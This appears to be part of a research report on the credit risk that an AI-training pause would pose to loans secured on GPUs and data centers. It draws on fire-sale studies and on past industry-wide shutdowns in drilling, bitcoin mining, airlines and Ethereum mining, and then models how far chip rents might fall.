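In *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?*, Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan (2007) used American defaults from 1982 to 1999 to try to separate the effect of a downturn from that of a fire sale. Creditors recovered less when the defaulted company's whole industry was in distress. They lost even more when the surviving companies were short of cash, particularly if the industry's assets had few other uses and the debt was secured on them. A downturn alone would not explain why competitors' cash matters, so this is good evidence for the fire-sale theory.

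Industry distress combined with specialized assets hurt senior unsecured creditors most. They have no collateral, so they probably suffer when secured lenders' collateral doesn't cover what those lenders are owed and they compete for the company's other assets. Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds would be in a similar position.

Acharya and colleagues also found that companies in distressed industries spent longer in bankruptcy and were more likely to be restructured than to be acquired or liquidated. That may sensibly avoid a fire sale when the assets last for decades, but chips lose value too quickly for a long delay.

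In *What Determines Creditor Recovery Rates?*, Mora (2012) repeated the test on data from 1978 to 2008, counting an industry as distressed in any year when its median company's share price fell by more than 30%. Recovery rates were 6.5 percentage points lower in distressed industries. That was about twice the drop that the ordinary link between share prices and recoveries would predict, which suggests that a crash does extra damage.

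Mora gives the wider economy a larger role in recoveries than Altman and colleagues do. In data up to 2010, the default rate no longer predicted recoveries to a statistically significant degree once Mora accounted for economic growth. Recessions also seem to cause much, but not all, of the distress in individual industries. In 1997, for example, health-care companies fell into distress because Medicare, the American public health insurance program, cut what it paid for some services. Of the cases Mora mentions, this is the closest to a government-ordered pause, because a policy change caused the distress.

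A drop of 6.5 points is small compared with the gap between the 90% and 60% recovery rates in the earlier illustrations. But it is an average across all kinds of industries. Companies in many of them own buildings and vehicles that other businesses can use, and in most of them some competitors could still buy the assets. An industry-wide pause that lasted for years would probably reduce chip lenders' recovery rates by much more than 6.5 points. A short pause that left labs free to serve customers might not put the industry in distress.

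### Telecom after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for the growing internet. Too many of them built along the same routes, the price of capacity collapsed, and many failed within a few years of each other. The natural buyers for their networks were other telecom companies, which already had too much fiber and large debts.

Altman and colleagues list telecom equipment, large aircraft and steelworks among the assets that piled up in 2000–2002. They note that recoveries were unusually low in those years, although only one was officially a recession year.

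WorldCom, the largest of the failed companies, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. Most of its bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Singapore's ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of it in 2003 for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $407 million. Tyco, which was not bankrupt, agreed in 2004 to sell an undersea network to India's VSNL for $130 million. The network had cost around $3 billion to build, so the price was about four cents per dollar of the original cost.

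Creditors lost less in most defaults by communications companies. Mora reports that these companies' defaulted debt fetched an average of 39.6% of its face value between 1970 and 2008, almost exactly the average for all industries. But the median was only 30%, and recoveries varied widely.

Stefan Hepp notes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* (2026) that the fiber networks became indispensable, but many of the financial structures behind them did not survive. Wang and Chen make a similar point in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) about the internet companies of the same years, many of which were badly overvalued even though their technology became central to the economy.

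This later success came too late for the first lenders, because the borrowers owed interest years before their networks carried enough traffic to cover it. When the borrowers defaulted, creditors had to settle for what the networks were worth at the time, and most of the later gains went to the new owners. Creditors who received shares and kept them could benefit from a recovery, but those gains were limited. When the American company Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011, it paid about $3 billion, including the debt it took on, which was only a quarter of what Global Crossing had owed when it failed.

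### How far the evidence applies to AI chips

Chips age much faster than fiber or aircraft, so a buyer has less to gain by waiting for better times. A two-year wait uses up 10% of the remaining life of a plane that can fly for another 20 years, but it uses up half the remaining life of the chips behind the specimen loan. If the chips sat idle for those two years, they would be worth about $4 billion at the end. A buyer on the first day of the pause should pay less than that, because it would also have to cover interest and storage.

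Waiting would be even less attractive if faster GPUs came out in the meantime. A long industry-wide pause might slow their release, since chip companies would have less reason to hurry out new designs that labs could not train on. Existing chips would then stay competitive for longer, though they would still wear out.

A site with a power connection is more like fiber. A lender who could afford to hold the site through a pause might eventually recover its money, as long as taxes, upkeep and interest did not cancel out the gain.

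Kermani and Ma (2020), in *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms*, found that companies' equipment and buildings fetch on average only 35% of their book value (cost minus depreciation) in liquidation. Mobility, durability and standardization explained a good part of the difference between industries. Nvidia GPUs are highly standardized and movable at a cost, but they are not durable.

Kermani and Ma also found that industry and economic conditions matter most for equipment that is not tailored to one company. This makes sense because equipment that suits only one company fetches little even in good times. The finding also suggests that Nvidia's GPUs, the easiest chips to re-lease when a single lab stops, could lose much of their value when every lab stops.

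AI lenders have one advantage over the telecom lenders of 2002, because some possible buyers are very rich. Hepp does not think the hyperscalers are in financial difficulty, and Wang and Chen also point to their strong balance sheets. But the hyperscalers have less money to spare than they used to. Their capital spending was about $380 billion in 2025, and Hepp expects roughly twice as much in 2026, which would put it on course to exceed the cash they earn from operations. They issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and had passed the 2025 total by mid-2026. They have also signed about $675 billion of leases that have not started.

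A pause might leave the hyperscalers with more cash, because they could cancel or postpone orders for new chips. The $8 billion of chips behind the specimen loan would cost them only about 1% of what they were expected to invest in 2026. But the hyperscalers rent chips to the labs that would stop training, so they might have idle chips of their own. They would buy more only at a low price, or if demand for inference grew fast enough to occupy the chips they already had.

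In a slump, companies suffer to different degrees, and the strongest can buy from the weakest. A legal ban would affect healthy and struggling labs on the same day, but it might apply only to the leading companies. Smaller AI companies could then still use the chips for training and might value them as highly as before. But few of them could raise the billions of dollars needed to buy a large cluster, and the larger companies with the money would have little use for the chips. Renting would help, but it would take many small companies to fill a cluster like Colossus.

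A ban could also end suddenly, while a ruined industry usually takes years to recover. If the law set an end date, buyers could estimate what the chips would be worth by then and bid accordingly. If the ban were open-ended, buyers would have to guess how long it would last, and they would probably bid less in case it was long.

Lenders do not seem to lend a smaller share of the value of chips than of aircraft, as they would if they took all this into account. The debt share was 62.5% in the xAI deal and about 70% in the CoreWeave deal, close to the 68.8% in the FedEx deal, although a plane lasts several times as long as a chip. AI lenders charge higher interest when a tenant's credit is weak, which compensates them for the risk that one tenant stops paying, but not necessarily for the risk that there is no other tenant to replace it.

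## What happened to equipment values when other industries stopped all at once?

A few industries have stopped almost as suddenly as AI labs would under a legal ban. The US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, and China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, but the owners could try to move their equipment abroad. The halt was worldwide when airlines grounded their planes in 2020 and when the cryptocurrency network Ethereum stopped using graphics chips in September 2022.

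### Drilling rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. On May 28, the US government imposed a six-month ban on most new drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. A court blocked the order in June, and the government issued a new one in July. It lifted the ban on October 12, seven weeks early.

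Oil companies rent most deepwater rigs from specialist owners, much as AI labs rent chips from neoclouds. The deepwater drilling ban halted drilling on 33 rigs but allowed some other work, such as repairs to existing wells. In mid-June, 18 of the 33 were doing useful work, including two drilling relief wells at the BP site, according to Offshore Engineer's *Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch*.

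Nearly two months after the government announced the six-month ban on deepwater drilling, only two of the 33 rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, according to Beaubouef's *Gulf of Mexico* (2010). Many people had expected the rigs to leave, and an accountant quoted in Hart Energy's *Rigs, Jobs Leave GoM* predicted that any that did would be gone for five to ten years. Owners also kept most of their crews, because skilled workers would have been expensive to replace. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a US government study, reports that owners said they could not do this through a longer ban.

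Most oil companies had long leases and still owed rent, but many negotiated a lower standby rate. One customer paid the rig owner Noble Corporation $145,000 a day to keep a rig waiting, and they planned to resume at $397,500 a day and add the lost months to the end of the contract, according to NS Energy's *Noble signs agreement on Clyde Boudreaux*. In early 2011, Shell agreed in principle to pay $156,000 a day for another Noble rig, rising to $242,000 in June and to $485,000 once the rig could drill or by August at the latest (gCaptain's *Shell secures 'Noble Jim Day' for GoM operations* (2011)). The standby rates for these two rigs were about a third to a half of the full rate.

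Adding the lost months to the end of a contract works for a rig that can operate for decades, but it would help a chip lender much less because the postponed rent would have to come from older chips.

The oil company Anadarko tried to stop paying altogether by claiming force majeure on three rigs, one of them Noble Corporation's. Noble replied that its rig could still do permitted work in the Gulf or drill abroad. A cloud company would make roughly the same argument to a lab that could still use its rented chips for inference. If Anadarko had been right, the typical Noble contract would have paid 80–100% of the normal rate for 15 to 30 days, after which either side could have ended it. A lender relying on a contract like that could lose its tenant within weeks of a government order. The companies settled their $100 million dispute in May 2012 (Hawkins 2012, *Anadarko, Noble Settle $100M Post-Spill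 Rig Contract Fight*).

Noble could afford the disruption. In its *Form 10-K* for 2010, it estimated that it had lost about $450 million in revenue, or 14% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. It still made a profit of $773 million and raised $1.25 billion of new debt during the year to help buy a competitor. Before the accident, debt made up only 10% of its capital.

The world market for rigs also recovered quickly. New contracts for the most capable rigs fell to $400,000–450,000 a day after the accident, but one reached $650,000 in March 2012, according to Hart Energy's *Newbuild Rigs, Higher Rates Illustrate Expanding Offshore Demand*. The ban probably caused only part of the dip, because rates had already fallen far below their 2007–2008 peak. High oil prices then helped rates recover.

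Diamond Offshore's rig Ocean Endeavor went through both the fall and the recovery. In 2010 Diamond moved it to Egypt at a rate UBS estimated at $225,000 a day, and the previous customer paid a $31 million fee to end its contract early (Oil & Gas Journal, *Ocean Endeavor to leave Gulf of Mexico for work off Egypt*). Diamond later contracted the rig out at $505,000 a day (gCaptain, *Diamond Offshore's Rates Rise*).

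The Gulf itself took much longer. Oil companies now had to show that they could contain a blowout, and regulators issued the first new deepwater permits only in late February 2011. For Shell, approval took about 200 days instead of 50. Greenberg (2012), in *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo*, counted the deepwater rigs at work:

| Date | Deepwater rigs working in the Gulf |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | About 33 |
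| October 2010, when the ban ended | 7 |
| End of February 2011 | 10 |
| End of July 2011 | 18 |
| February 2012 | 24 |

Gulf drilling returned to its earlier level in 2013 (Offshore's *Gulf drilling rebounds to pre-Macondo levels*), more than two years after the end of a ban that lasted less than five months. Critics called the delay a "permitorium", according to the House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012). But some of the delay would have happened without a ban, because an accident that serious would have led to new safety rules.

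Shallow-water drilling was legal throughout, but permits for it slowed too. Seahawk Drilling, which owned 20 shallow-water rigs, went bankrupt in February 2011 and agreed to sell them to a competitor for about $105 million, mostly in shares. Seahawk Drilling (2011) announced that the price included enough cash to repay its debt of about $25 million. Its lenders could be repaid even in a badly disrupted market because they had lent so little against the rigs.

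The closest AI equivalent would be an order from the US government that stopped large training runs for six months but left inference alone. Labs might then have to pass new safety tests before resuming, as oil companies did, which could easily create a queue for permits. But the comparison is too optimistic about the equipment. The same rigs could drill for the same oil when the ban ended, whereas a lab that resumed training after two years would probably want newer chips. Rig owners could also send their rigs abroad, but export controls would limit where American chips could go.

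### Bitcoin machines in China, 2021

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays new bitcoin to whoever guesses first. The machines have almost no other use. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. In May and June 2021, the Chinese authorities ordered the remaining mines to close, with no end date.

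Many Chinese miners sold their machines, and prices fell within weeks. The table shows how prices changed over about a month, using figures from Harper's *Bitcoin ASIC Prices Hit Hard In Response to China Ban* and Hashrate Index's *The Great Hashrate Migration Is Underway*. The Antminer S9 was an old model and the S19 Pro a recent one.

| Machine | China | United States or North America | Russia, Kazakhstan and nearby countries |
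|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | Down 40% | Down 38% | Down 18% |
| Antminer S19 Pro | Down about 40% | Down about 40% | Down 12% |

The price of bitcoin also fell by roughly half between mid-April and late June, which would have made the machines cheaper even without the ban. But bitcoin's price is the same everywhere, so its fall doesn't explain why machines held their value so much better in Russia and Kazakhstan than in the United States. One likely reason is that miners in Russia and Kazakhstan could plug in more machines at short notice. A used machine is worth little to a buyer with no site and no cheap power, and Harper's *China Banned Bitcoin Mining* described Chinese miners searching the world for both.

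The main manufacturer, Bitmain, responded by suspending immediate sales of new machines worldwide, according to The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders* (2021). This probably kept prices for used machines from falling further. Nvidia might do the same in an AI pause, though it would give up far more revenue.

A 40% fall would leave the chips behind the specimen loan worth $4.8 billion, and the lenders would recover 72% after selling costs. Owners of mining machines who waited did better than that. In the months after China's ban, 14 large mining companies moved more than two million machines out of the country, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by fDi Intelligence. The American share of mining power rose from 21.8% to 35.4% between June and August, though part of that increase came from the fall in China's share, which raised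 every other country's. By the end of the year, the world's total mining power had returned to about its level before the ban.

More than 700,000 machines stayed switched off in storage in China, most of them older, cheaper models, according to Notebookcheck. Moving a machine costs about the same whatever its age, so the oldest were the least worth moving.

Prices recovered within months mainly because bitcoin rose to a record high in November 2021. The network's design also helped, because it pays out about 900 bitcoin a day however many machines are running. When the Chinese miners switched off, everyone else's machines earned more, which created buyers for the machines the ban had displaced. "I hate to say it, but it's good for us," the head of an American mining company told The Information.

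The same would be only partly true if the United States paused AI training on its own. Foreign labs would gain customers and might want more chips, but they would have no guaranteed fixed reward to share, as Bitcoin miners do. They might also be too few to support chip prices. When China banned mining, more than half of the world's mining power was already elsewhere, whereas the United States still has far more AI computing than any rival.

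### Passenger planes, 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments closed borders to slow Covid-19, and most people stopped flying. Airlines parked roughly half of the world's passenger planes, according to Aviation News Online's *Kroll expects downward pressure on lease rates*. Owners could not move the planes to another market, and nobody knew how long the halt would last.

Many airlines rent their planes from leasing companies, which had borrowed heavily to buy them. Airfinance Journal's *Covid-19* found that 24 of these companies owned about $170 billion of aircraft and owed $130 billion. Their debts were about 76% of the recorded value of their planes, almost exactly the loan-to-value ratio of the specimen loan. The pandemic had barely begun to affect most of their accounts. An exception was Nordic Aviation Capital, which lost $639 million in its 2019–20 financial year and filed for bankruptcy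 in December 2021.

The aviation consultancy IBA (2020) reported that by the start of April 2020, many or most of the airlines renting planes from aircraft-backed bond deals had asked to postpone their rent. In these deals, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) owns a group of planes and uses the rent to pay several layers of bondholders, starting with the most senior. IBA and its partner Split Rock Aviation expected few defaults, partly because many deals had a standby credit line that could cover up to nine months of payments (Airline Routes & Ground Services).

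The credit lines protected senior bondholders, but not the most junior ones. Airfinance Journal's *KBRA takes rating actions on 155 ABS structures* describes the position that August:

- In 22 deals, airlines were behind on between 24% and 77% of their lease payments.
- In 35 deals, cash flow had dropped below a set multiple of the debt payments, typically 1.15. This triggered a rule that directs cash to paying down the debt faster.
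- Of 49 junior securities, 26 had received no cash, and their interest was between one and eight months late.

If a deal's cash flow is 1.15 times its debt payments, that cash flow can fall only another 13% before it no longer covers them. Rating agencies responded with downgrades. S&P had cut its ratings on 61 aircraft and engine securities by October, and KBRA cut 81 in September alone, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Aircraft ABS Buffeted by COVID-19 Turbulence* (2020).

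During the pandemic, rents for many types of plane fell further than the planes' values, and some owners agreed to charge only for the hours flown (Aviation Today's *COVID-19's Impact on Commercial Aircraft Values*). Values probably fell less because two years of low rent are a small part of what a plane will earn over its life. Chips earn rent for only a few years, so their resale values should follow rents down much more closely.

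The type of plane also mattered. KBRA expected large, long-distance planes to lose the most value because fewer airlines use them, which fits what Benmelech and Bergman found in earlier bankruptcies. According to AlixPartners' *COVID-19's impact on aircraft lessors*, cargo planes were in demand, and owners could sell old passenger planes for parts.

Two other things probably kept owners from losing more. Regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the grounding kept new planes off the market. Governments also gave airlines a lot of money, and KBRA warned that aircraft values could fall further when the first American aid programs expired that September (Monitor Daily).

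In October 2020, rating agencies thought air travel would not recover until 2023 at the earliest (Ivey, *Aviation ABS See Downgrades, Recovery Years Away*, 2020). Fitch still had a negative outlook for aircraft-backed bonds in May 2021 (Structured Finance Association, *Aircraft ABS performance outlook expected to remain negative*, 2021). The first full year in which worldwide passenger traffic exceeded its 2019 level was 2024. Popular single-aisle planes regained their value sooner, partly because Boeing and Airbus were slow to deliver new ones.

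The airline grounding most resembles an international halt that restricts inference as well as training, since tenants everywhere would lose their income at once. But governments paid to keep airlines going, and they might be less generous to AI labs they had deliberately stopped. A ban on training alone would be milder than the grounding, because labs could still earn money from their existing models.

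### Graphics cards after Ethereum's switch, 2022

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, used to pay miners in its currency, ether, for computing work they did mostly on graphics cards. The GPUs in these cards are similar to those in AI data centers but are cheaper and have less memory. On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a method in which people put up ether as a deposit instead of doing computing work. The switch permanently ended all income from mining ether that day.

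The cards still worked, and miners could sell them to gamers or use them to mine other currencies. But those currencies were much smaller, and mining them quickly became unprofitable for most people when Ethereum's miners arrived. CoreWeave, which had started as an Ethereum miner, had already moved into renting GPUs to other companies.

The effect on prices is hard to isolate, even though the switch happened on a single day. Developers had promised it for years and settled on an approximate date about a month ahead, so miners had time to sell early. Ether's price had fallen by about two-thirds since November 2021, which would have reduced demand for the cards anyway. Five days after the switch, Nvidia announced a new generation of cards. Comparing prices just before and after September 15 would miss the early sales and include some of the effect of the new cards.

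China's crackdown on crypto mining in 2021 had a similar but smaller effect. Ethereum's mining power dropped by more than 20%, and miners sold off used cards, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas*. Ethereum's switch away from mining in 2022 also seems to have hurt Nvidia. Its gaming revenue in the quarter that included the switch was about half what it had been a year earlier, although Nvidia was also clearing unsold stock.

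The early sales matter to lenders because a pause could reduce the value of their collateral long before it took effect. If Congress passed a law in January that banned large training runs starting in July, buyers would lower their bids in January. A lender that waited for the tenant to miss a payment in August would be selling into a market that had been weak for months.

Ethereum's switch away from mining is the nearest match for a permanent, industry-wide ban on training that still allows inference. The biggest difference is the size of the remaining market. Millions of people play games on graphics cards and buy them one at a time, but inference would have to grow several times over to replace the demand lost from research. A rack of 72 GPUs also needs a data center, and few buyers have one with spare room.

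### Loans against mining machines

Lenders issued almost $4 billion of loans secured on bitcoin-mining machines during the boom that ended in 2022. These loans are the best record of what happens when lenders repossess fast-aging computers in a falling market, although no government shut the industry down that year. The machines were often the only collateral because miners could dictate terms during the boom (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Crypto lenders face miner defaults*).

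By the end of 2022, recent models of bitcoin-mining machines had lost about 85% of their value, according to American Banker's *Crypto lenders morph into miners as repossessed rigs pile up*. Bitcoin's price fell 58% that year. The machines lost more of their value because their owners still had to pay for electricity, which was getting more expensive.

During 2022, the market value of a day's output from one unit of mining power fell 75%, from as much as $240 to $60, according to figures from the miner Iris Energy in TheEnergyMag's *NYDIG, IREN Reach Confidential Settlement After Failed Appeal and Looming Examination* (2025). Running that unit cost two of Iris's special-purpose vehicles about $41 a day, so at market prices the daily profit would have shrunk 91%, from $199 to $19.

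Aging also explains some of the loss, but probably not most of it. *Foolish Lenders* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) points out that Bitmain released a more efficient chip about every 18 months, and quotes an estimate that machines became unprofitable after less than 1.29 years on average. That seems too short a period for estimating resale value, since the Antminer S9 went on sale in 2016 and still sold for $228 in China in 2021. If machines lost value evenly over four years, a year of aging would reduce their value by 25%, and the market decline would have to remove 80% of the remaining value to produce an 85% loss overall.

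GPUs are less exposed to electricity costs. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use perhaps 10 to 15 cents of electricity an hour, and the chip rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. If the rent fell by 75%, it would still cover the electricity several times over, though not necessarily the building, staff and debt. Owners would therefore keep most chips running at rents far below today's. That would help the chips' scrap value, but it would also keep rents low because the supply of computing would barely shrink.

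The specialist lender NYDIG took back tens of thousands of mining machines, including 26,200 that Stronghold Digital Mining handed over to cancel a $67 million debt. The table covers two later cases. Its sources are Bloomberg's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm Sends 27,403 Mining Machines to Lender NYDIG* (2023) and the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in the Iris dispute, *PricewaterhouseCoopers Inc in its Capacity as Foreign Representative* (2024). The recovery rates exclude interest and legal costs.

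| Borrower | Debt | Value of the machines the lender took | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | $38.6m | About $25m | 65% |
| Two Iris Energy SPVs | About $115m | $21m | 18%, or 36% with a later settlement |

The borrowers in the Iris case were SPVs much like those in AI deals. They owned about 36,400 machines and no sites. Iris, their parent, sold them space and electricity and bought their output, at fixed prices that left them almost no profit. They could make their loan payments only with Iris's help. In November 2022, Iris said the machines could earn about $2 million a month, while the loans required $7 million. Iris stopped helping, the SPVs defaulted, and Iris's other subsidiaries ended the hosting agreements. When NYDIG's staff came to inspect their collateral, they found the machines still on the racks but unplugged.

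Iris had estimated that the machines were worth $65–70 million that month. A Canadian court appointed a receiver in February 2023, and the sale began on June 21, seven months after the shutdown (PwC's *Receiver statement regarding the Sale and Solicitation Process for assets* (2023)). NYDIG bought the machines itself, mainly by canceling $21 million of what it was owed. Bitcoin was worth more by then than in November, so its price doesn't explain the drop. The machines were older and had been idle for months, and used ones were plentiful. Iris's estimate may also have been too high, or NYDIG's bid too low, since a lender with no serious competition has little reason to bid more.

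NYDIG had no direct claim on the parent company, but a Canadian court ruled that the agreements for the SPVs' output should be void because they had kept the SPVs from earning enough to repay their creditors. In August 2025, after almost three years of litigation, the parent agreed to pay $20 million to settle, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Discloses $20M Settlement With NYDIG* (2025).

By then, the parent had renamed itself IREN and was expanding its AI business, and its shares were at a record high. It had kept its data centers and power connections, which were not part of NYDIG's collateral. The case supports Feeley's view that the lasting value is in the sites. It also suggests that lenders to an AI company's SPV should check whether the company pays the SPV a market rent, and what happens if it decides to stop.

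Some lenders avoided selling the machines. NYDIG took over machines and paid the miner Greenidge to run them, and the lender Foundry tried to sign agreements with miners and the owners of their sites so that it could step in after a default and keep mining (Blockworks). Reliable sites with cheap electricity were hard to find, though, according to an industry executive quoted in American Banker. In an industry-wide AI pause, lenders might find space more easily because other labs would have idle sites, but paying tenants would be scarcer.

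Lenders could also try to keep borrowers from defaulting. The investment firm Compass Point advised them to reduce miners' monthly payments, because otherwise miners might hand back their machines and buy new ones for less (Fortune (2022)). Similarly, an AI company that had not guaranteed its SPV's debt could let the SPV default and rent equivalent chips from somebody else at the new, lower price.

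### What protected owners and lenders

The four shutdowns differed in whether the equipment had other uses, whether it could go somewhere else, how long owners expected to wait and how much they owed.

| Shutdown | Other uses | Other places | Expected length | Owners' debts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf drilling, 2010 | Some repair and relief work | Yes | Six months | Low at Noble and Seahawk | Under two years for new contracts worldwide; until 2013 in the Gulf |
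| Mining in China, 2021 | Almost none | Yes, with a site and power | Permanent | Varied; some miners were short of cash | Within months, thanks to bitcoin's price |
| Airlines, 2020 | Cargo, parts | No | Unknown | High | Around three years, and longer for some planes |
| Ethereum, 2022 | Gaming, minor currencies | No | Permanent | Varied; many owners were individuals | None for mining ether |

These four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each feature matters, but the effect of debt is the easiest to see. Seahawk and the Iris SPVs both failed when their entire industries were in trouble. Seahawk owed about a quarter of what its business sold for, so the sale covered the debt. The SPVs owed more than five times what their machines fetched.

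Being able to move equipment to another country did not always protect its value. Recent mining machines lost as much value in the United States, where mining was legal, as in China, where it was not. Rigs did better because oil companies in other countries already had wells for them to drill. An AI lender counting on foreign buyers would similarly need those buyers to have power and data centers ready, and permission to import the chips.

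Rig owners who expected a short wait had a reason to keep their crews and maintain their equipment. If AI labs and neoclouds expected to resume within six months, they would probably keep their engineers too, and any cluster a lender seized would be in better condition. If the pause had no end date, they would have little reason to keep paying people to look after idle machines.

Under an international halt of the kind MIRI proposes, chips could still be used for inference, but their owners would have large debts, no other market to sell them in and no firm date for the halt to end. Airlines were in much the same position in 2020, though most of their planes had enough useful life left to fly again when passengers returned. The chips behind the specimen loan have only four years of useful life, about as long as air travel took to recover.

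## What would chips and sites be worth if training stopped everywhere?

An industry-wide ban on training would remove AI labs' main reason for wanting more chips, but the resale price of a repossessed cluster would not necessarily collapse right away. Labs also use chips to serve customers, and many other companies use them without ever training a frontier model. The chips' value would depend on how much more computing these users would buy, and at what price.

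### How much computing goes to research

Research seems to be Anthropic's largest use of computing by far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the same six months. If all of that went on computing, customers accounted for about 27% of the total and research for at most 73%. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure for research, which would put research's share at 80%. That figure is larger than EconoTimes' total, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

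OpenAI's accounts are also hard to interpret. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the technology news site TechSpot, but only $10.6 billion of that went to Microsoft, which supplied much of its computing.

The table gives several estimates of the share of computing that serves customers. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the payments to Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split for 2025. For 2026, the table compares the research firm Sacra's projection of inference costs with the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing.

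| Lab and period | Basis of the estimate | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8bn of $5.8bn spent on computing | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $6.0bn of $16.6bn paid to Microsoft | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Reported figures, according to Epoch AI | About 50% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $14.1bn of about $50bn | 28% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4bn of $8.9bn | 27% |

All of these shares are higher than the 19% at Larsen and Dean's example company. A lab that starts with a higher share has less spare computing capacity to sell when research stops.

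Epoch AI found that the final training runs for finished models account for only a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI also spends heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. A ban on large final runs alone would therefore free few chips, and rents would fall sharply only if the ban covered experiments too.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media. A pause that applied only to frontier labs would not restrict these other uses.

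### How far rents might fall

The formula for one lab's departure also works when every lab moves chips from research to customers:

**P1/P0 = (q0/q1)^(1/ε)**

Here q0 is the computing that customers used before the pause, q1 is the amount they must use afterwards to keep the chips busy, and ε is again the elasticity of demand. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' use must rise from 19 units to 51. If ε is 1, rents fall by 63%, to 19/51 of their old level.

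| Starting point | Fall at ε = 2 | Fall at ε = 1 | Fall at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example company: customers' use rises from 19 to 51 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Anthropic's estimated split: from 27 to 51 | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| Whole market: all use outside the labs rises from 64 to 78 | 10% | 18% | 34% |

The whole-market row assumes that labs like the example company have 45% of the world's AI chips and everyone else has 55%. Before the pause, the labs' customers use about 9 units, which brings all outside use to 64. After it, the labs have 23 units to sell, so outside use has to reach 78. The extra chips push rents down by much less because they are spread over this larger market. The specimen loan breaks even at a 16.7% fall in prices, so at ε = 1 its lenders would lose only a little.

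That row is probably too optimistic. Companies outside the frontier labs have their own chips and contracts, and they may not have software that runs on Google's TPUs. An international halt could also stop some of their training. The labs' share of the market is also growing. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two labs that start with 20% of the world's AI computing and expand a third faster than everyone else double their share in two and a half years. The later a pause came, the closer the market would be to the example-company row.

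A lender could also try to fill a cluster with many small tenants. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) models a site with 720 chips and estimates that it can bill for only about 60% of its theoretical output. Most of the loss comes from chips that sit idle or are held in reserve for bursts of demand. If eight tenants with different busy periods shared the site, the figure would rise to 67%, which is 12% more output to sell. But the gain shrinks when the tenants' demand rises and falls together, as it might if they were all AI companies in the same slump.

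### Would customers use more if AI were cheaper?

The elasticity of demand matters more than anything else in the table, and nobody seems to have measured it well. The rough estimate of 1.2, based on November's token prices, is probably too high.

Demand for AI services seems to depend on price. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of what it costs. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes companies moving to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. Customers who left because of the price might come back if it fell.

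It is much less clear that they would use 2.7 times as much. Goldman Sachs has barred employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools, and MacCarthy and Klaus report that the bank was worried about risk and productivity as well as expense. A price cut would address only the expense. MacCarthy and Klaus also expect businesses to need decades to reorganize their work around AI.

Labs would have to find enough demand to use the chips on the way. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models. Even at very low prices, companies could hardly find useful work for a large share of those agents, and check their output, within a few months. The ε = 0.5 column may therefore be the best guide to the start of a pause, and the ε = 1 or ε = 2 column to what happens after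 a year or two.

A price cut also raises the labs' total revenue if elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if elasticity is below 1. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second, according to Sacra. Suppose every lab had a ratio of 1.72 and the example company's split, and prices for AI services fell by the percentages in the first row of the table. At ε = 2, revenue would rise to 2.8 times computing costs, and at ε = 1 it would stay at 1.72 times. At ε = 0.5, it would drop to 0.64 times, and the labs could not pay for their computing even if they had no other expenses. Revenue would equal computing costs at an elasticity of about 0.65.

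Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic can offset falling prices if use grows faster than prices fall. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether use would grow that fast without new models.

### Who would absorb the price cuts?

Customers pay for tokens, while lenders care about the rent on chips. The two prices may fall by different amounts because labs' profit margins can shrink or grow.

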